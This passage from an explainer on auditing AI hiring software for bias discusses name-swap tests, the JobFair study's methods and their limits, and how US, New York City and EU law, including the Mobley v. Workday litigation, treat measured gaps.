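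Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which employers who followed algorithmic recommendations hired better or less conventional candidates. They also cite one in which people's judgements were more discriminatory with the recommendations than without them. In another, recruiters shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time when they had fewer applications to review. At pymetrics, where a position drew 2,404 applications on average, an applicant the algorithm did not recommend probably had little chance of anyone reading her file.

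A test can also miss bias if it checks a coarser result than the one the recruiter sees. Some of pymetrics's clients saw only whether the system recommended an applicant, while others saw red, yellow and green labels or five tiers. If changing a name moved candidates from "highly recommend" to "recommend", an auditor who checked only for a recommendation would find no change, but a recruiter who started with the "highly recommend" group might never reach those candidates. The auditor should measure changes in whatever the recruiter sees. An employer who wants to know the effect on interviews could randomly show recruiters the result for one version or the other and compare whom they invite.

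## Deciding whether a measured difference is unfair or unlawful

An auditor may find that women's names raise scores by one point, and that neither chance nor wording explains the difference. That result shows how the system behaves, but not whether it is unfair. People who accept the measurement may still disagree about fairness, and whether the difference is unlawful depends on separate legal tests.

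### Gaps that favour a disadvantaged group

Most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women or Black applicants, so an auditor may well have to judge a gap of this kind. One objection to a gap that favours women is that a man loses out because of his name, which has nothing to do with the work, even though he did not cause the disadvantages that women face. Another is that the benefit is badly targeted, because a bonus for women's names helps a woman with an unbroken career as much as one who lost two years to childcare. The third is that nobody chose the preference. An employer who sets up a programme to recruit women can explain its purpose, its size and when it will end, whereas a language model's preference is a by-product of training and may change with the next version.

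The case for tolerating the gap is that equal treatment at one step of the hiring process has little value when the other steps are unequal. In the earlier example of a system without names, the average woman scored 3.8 points less than the average man because of experience, career breaks and the word "women's". A one-point bonus for women's names would have cut that difference to 2.8 points, and an auditor who insisted on removing the bonus would have widened it again.

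This second argument works only if the other disadvantage exists at the employer being audited and is unfair. Kline and colleagues found firms that favoured men and firms that favoured women, so giving women the same bonus everywhere would worsen the bias at firms that already favour them. Where the auditor can identify an unfair deduction, removing it helps the women who actually lost points. The offset is therefore a better reason to fix the other problem first than to keep an unexplained preference.

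### Accurate inferences from group membership

A system might favour women because it infers something that the application does not state. For example, if women stay in a certain job longer than men on average, the system might give them a point for it. Employers rely on generalisations all the time. Few people object when employers ask for degrees, although some people without degrees are at least as capable as some who have them. An employer who ignores an accurate generalisation will make more mistakes. Using one can also help people who have faced obstacles, as in the earlier example of System two, where an accurate regression gave women ten extra points.

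One objection to relying on accurate generalisations about groups is that people have a claim to be judged as individuals. Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), argues that this means giving reasonable weight to the evidence of how a person has shaped her own life. If a man has stayed ten years in each of his jobs, lowering his score because other men tend to leave sooner disregards that evidence. Another objection is that a generalisation may be accurate only because of earlier unfairness. If employers don't train women because they expect them to leave, more women will leave.

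American law largely supports the critics' position. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that required women to contribute about 15% more than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that this was true but still held the plan unlawful, because many women do not outlive the average man and Title VII protects individuals.

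A swap test measures a gap without revealing the reason for it. In 2024, *JobFair* tried to separate two reasons that economists had long distinguished in human employers. Taste-based bias is a plain preference for one group. Statistical bias uses the group as a substitute for missing information, so it should shrink as the résumé supplies more. The researchers stated the applicant's gender on each of 300 résumés, cut the résumés at random to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content, and fitted the equation

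$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \log(I_{it}) + u_{it}$$

Here $D_{it}$ is the number of places by which version $t$ of résumé $i$ ranks lower when it states that the applicant is male, $I_{it}$ is the number of words left, and $u_{it}$ is the remaining variation. If $\beta$ differs from zero, the gap depends on how much information the résumé contains. For eight of the ten models, $\beta$ did not differ significantly from zero, and the researchers classed those models' bias as taste-based, which they consider more serious.

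The evidence for that conclusion is weak. To allow for 100 tests, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0005. Such a strict threshold makes it easy to miss a real change, and missing one here leads to the more serious verdict.

They also treat $\alpha_i$ as the part of the gap that information cannot remove, but it is the gap that the equation predicts for a one-word résumé, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, $\alpha$ was 0.553 and $\beta$ was −0.066. With natural logarithms, the predicted gap falls from 0.25 places at 100 words to 0.10 at 1,000, and would reach zero at about 4,400. Few résumés are that long, but the estimates don't show that any of the gap is a fixed preference.

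Even a gap that stays constant as applications include more information may not reflect prejudice, because the model may be using group membership to predict something résumés never mention, such as how long the person will stay. The experiment is still useful to an employer, who could narrow a gap that shrinks with more information by asking for fuller applications. It matters less for the legal verdict, because *Manhart* rules out decisions based on accurate generalizations about a group as well as those based on prejudice.

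### Differences without a direction

Some systems change many decisions when the applicant's name changes but favour neither group overall. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that such arbitrariness is usually not wrong in itself when a single employer is responsible, because applicants have no general right to the best possible selection method and can apply elsewhere. In the paper's view, the moral problem arises when many employers use the same system, because one arbitrary feature can then shut the same person out of a large part of the job market.

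Suppose ten employers each shortlist 30% of equally good applicants. If each makes its own arbitrary choice, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If all ten use one system that always gives her application the same result, the chance is 70%. By this reasoning, an employer who sets a model's temperature to zero makes its answers easier to audit but may make things worse, because an unlucky applicant gets the same answer from every employer using the model. For this reason, Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to the decisions.

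Creel and Hellman's view seems more workable than treating arbitrariness as unfair even at one employer, because it focuses on the cases where arbitrariness does the most damage. Someone could object that people put work into an application because the employer has told them it will judge their qualifications, and a decision that depends on an irrelevant word breaks that understanding. But every cutoff separates people who barely differ, and human recruiters are inconsistent too.

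A system can also be more arbitrary towards one group than another. *JobFair* uses the term "spread bias" for cases where one group's results vary more than the other's, although the averages may be equal. It classes this as a form of unequal treatment but notes that applicants who like risk might prefer the greater variation. It found no spread bias in the ten models it tested.

### Features that matter for the job

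Under Title VII, an employer can defend some differences based on sex, religion or national origin by showing that the attribute is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business, as when a director casts an actress in a woman's role. Customers' preference for dealing with men is not normally enough. Title VII makes no such exception for race.

Most disputes are about features that correlate with the protected attribute, such as career breaks. A hospital has good reason to care how recently a surgeon has operated, and a career break is some evidence of that. The same break indicates much less about a receptionist. An auditor can check whether breaks predict performance among women alone and among men alone. If they predict nothing within either group, a system that penalises them is probably using them as a stand-in for gender or for the habits of past recruiters. If they do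 predict performance, the employer should still consider whether it could measure the relevant skill directly, as the hospital could by asking for the date of the surgeon's last operation.

### How small a gap can be ignored

How much a one-point gap matters depends on the spread of scores and on the cutoff. In the table, men's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the system would add one point to each man's score if his application carried a woman's name.

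| Men shortlisted | Same men under women's names | Impact ratio | Places lost per 100,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 54.0% | 0.93 | 3,980 |
| 15.9% | 18.4% | 0.86 | 2,540 |
| 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.79 | 600 |

The two usual ways of judging the size of a difference give opposite results here. The most men lose a place under a lenient cutoff, but the ratio of selection rates falls below four-fifths only under the strictest one.

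A small directional gap can matter even though ordinary noise may move a score by more than a point, because noise harms members of every group while the gap always disadvantages the same group. The harm also accumulates across employers when many of them use the same vendor. The cost of a remedy should matter too. If an employer can eliminate the effect by hiding names from the system, even a small effect is hard to justify.

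Statistical significance does not show whether a difference is unfair or unlawful either. In *JobFair*, every combination of model and industry that failed the four-fifths rule also failed a significance test, but some failed only the significance test. *JobFair* concludes that the four-fifths rule misses bias, but the rule checks whether a gap is large, while a significance test checks whether there is a gap at all.

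### Disparate treatment and the one-change test

Title VII forbids employers from treating an individual worse "because of" race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, the Supreme Court said that the way to test for such a cause is to alter a single fact and ask whether the result would have been different. A fact that makes a difference is a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. An attribute-swap test follows this procedure almost literally.

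Under the same opinion, an event can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot escape liability by showing that weak experience also contributed to a rejection. The statute also protects individuals, so treating the groups equally is no defence. In the Court's example, an employer fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine, and both have a claim. Likewise, a net gap of zero does not excuse a system that rejects some women and some men because of their sex, though each would have to show that sex, not random variation, caused the rejection.

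In *Bostock*, the justices disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing an employee's sex. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. Justice Alito, dissenting, argued that the right comparison was with a woman attracted to women. The majority's comparison is now the law for sexual orientation, but it doesn't settle whether an auditor who replaces a woman's name with a man's should also replace her women's college.

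A disparate treatment claim also requires intentional discrimination, not just a but-for cause, though the employer need not be hostile. In *United Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court found that a company had discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though its stated aim was to protect their children. That company had a written policy. It is much less clear that an employer intends to discriminate when it does not know that its software favors one group. The employer's position weakens if an audit reveals the bias and it keeps using the software unchanged.

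The same rules apply when the gap favours women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. Older decisions allow some voluntary programmes that correct a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, if they are temporary and do not unnecessarily harm other workers. An accidental preference in a language model is not such a programme. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs because of race or sex, which is a serious obstacle to a deliberate bonus like System two's.

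### Disparate impact and selection rates

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The applicant first shows that a particular practice selects her group at a substantially lower rate. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

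The analysis therefore starts with selection rates among real applicants. Under the 1978 federal guidelines that introduced the four-fifths rule, a gap too small to breach the rule can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A name swap can help at the later stages. If it shows that women's names account for half of a gap, the use of names is part of the practice that causes the gap, and hiding them is an obvious alternative.

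### From a laboratory test to an employer's decision

Suppose researchers find that a general-purpose model favours men's names, and a woman cites their study to show that an employer would not have rejected her if she were a man. The study is weak evidence for her claim, even if the employer's software uses the same model. The researchers measured only an average over many invented applicants. The employer's software may have removed her name before the model received her application, or given the model different instructions from the ones in the study. She may have scored 20 points below the cutoff, so that a two-point penalty made no difference. A recruiter may also have rejected her without looking at the score.

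A much better test would resubmit her application to the employer's system under several men's and women's names, with the same system version, instructions and competing applicants as on the day she applied. She would need the employer's records to do this. A laboratory study may still help her argue that a court should order the employer to produce them.

### The case against Workday

The best-known American case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, concerns selection rates rather than name swaps. According to Judge Rita Lin's order, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him and similar applicants on the basis of race, age and disability. Workday sells these tools to employers and did not itself decide whether to hire him. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the court still found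 it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

In 2025, the court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for the age claim, HR Dive reports. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The court disagreed, and in July 2026 it refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

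A ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with the latest version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe four outcomes:

- Claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act can proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. The company may be directly liable for its own conduct there, even towards applicants who live elsewhere.
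- One plaintiff's disability claim can proceed. She alleges that such tools can detect signs of illness such as medical leave and screen people out because of them.
- The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of disparate impact on Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it.
- She also struck out, for the same reason, a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring.

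A name swap would be of limited use in this case because it could not test the disability claim. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer, and a name reveals neither. An auditor would have to edit the gaps in her work history instead. These rulings decide only which claims can go forward, not whether the tools discriminate.

The plaintiffs suing Workday may never see evidence from the company's own bias tests. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

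### Federal policy and California's rules

The federal government has withdrawn from enforcing disparate impact law. An April 2025 executive order made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, the remaining charges based only on disparate impact. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case are doing, though they have to pay for the investigation themselves.

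Since October 2025, California regulations have stated that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems, including those that discriminate through a proxy. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not require an audit, but they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and how the employer responded. If a swap test shows a gap and the employer changes nothing, the test could therefore hurt the employer's case. An employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them, since courts do not usually let a party rely on evidence that it withholds.

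### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit but not a swap test. Official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says an independent auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median. *Null Compliance* (2024) objects to the name "bias audit" because the law covers only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. An audit can satisfy the law without examining age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case.

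The audit must use data from real applicants, and auditors cannot use software to guess their race or gender. Auditors may use test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and the city sets no requirements for its contents. Matched pairs would apparently qualify, but an impact ratio calculated from them would show only the effect of the names. The law also does not apply when an employer uses a tool to search a bank of résumés or to invite applications, so it does not cover people the software never showed the employer. DCWP adds that other discrimination laws may still require an employer to act on a low ratio.

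In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The city's complaints line also misrouted 75% of the staff's test calls, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

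Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve its reviews of published audits and to use technical experts more. But it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

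### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates hiring software as a product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's examples also include a tool that screens applicants for apprenticeships, because apprentices count as employees. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 10* text requires that the data be examined for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, but it does not prescribe an impact ratio or a swap test.

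These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards as one reason. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the duties apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Developers therefore still lack an official method for testing for bias. Europe's older laws against direct and indirect discrimination still apply.

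The 2026 amendments also let developers and employers process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. A developer can test whether its system responds to names by swapping them on invented résumés, so it would struggle to justify collecting ethnic data for that purpose. It would have a much stronger case for using ethnic data to measure how often the system shortlists real applicants from each group, because invented résumés cannot show this.

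### A verdict on a one-point gap

In a hypothetical audit, an employer's system scores applications from 0 to 100 and shortlists those that score at least 80. The auditor tests 2,000 applications under both men's and women's names. Women's names raise the score by 1.0 point on average, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2, and benign edits have no average effect. The auditor also obtains the results of 1,000 real men and 1,000 real women. The women have less experience on average, which lowers their average score by two points. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

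| | Men | Women | Women, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Shortlisted | 159 | 136 | 115 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

**The name should make no difference.** The system fails this standard because 184 of the men would have reached the shortlist under women's names, instead of 159, so 25 men lost a place because of their names. Any of them who could show that he scored between 79 and 80 would have a good argument that his sex was a but-for cause of his rejection. He would still have to prove intent, which would be easier if the employer had read the audit and done nothing.

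**Neither group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the other's.** The system passes, with a ratio of 0.86. A report under Local Law 144 would publish that ratio, but it would not show that the system gives women's names a bonus. If the employer removes the bonus and changes nothing else, the ratio drops to 0.72 and the system fails. The employer would then have to show that the points for experience are related to the job.

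**A preference is acceptable only if it offsets an unfair disadvantage.** If the job needs all the experience that the system rewards, the women have suffered no unfair disadvantage and the bonus is unfair to men. If five years are enough but the system keeps adding points for every year after that, the women's two-point loss is unfair and the bonus offsets half of it. The bonus is still poorly targeted, because it also goes to women with long careers and does nothing for men with short ones.

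The auditor should therefore advise the employer to find out whether experience beyond five years improves performance before hiding the names. If it does not, the employer can stop rewarding the extra years and hide the names at the same time. If the extra years account for the whole two-point loss, women and men would then have the same average score, and the system would meet all three standards.
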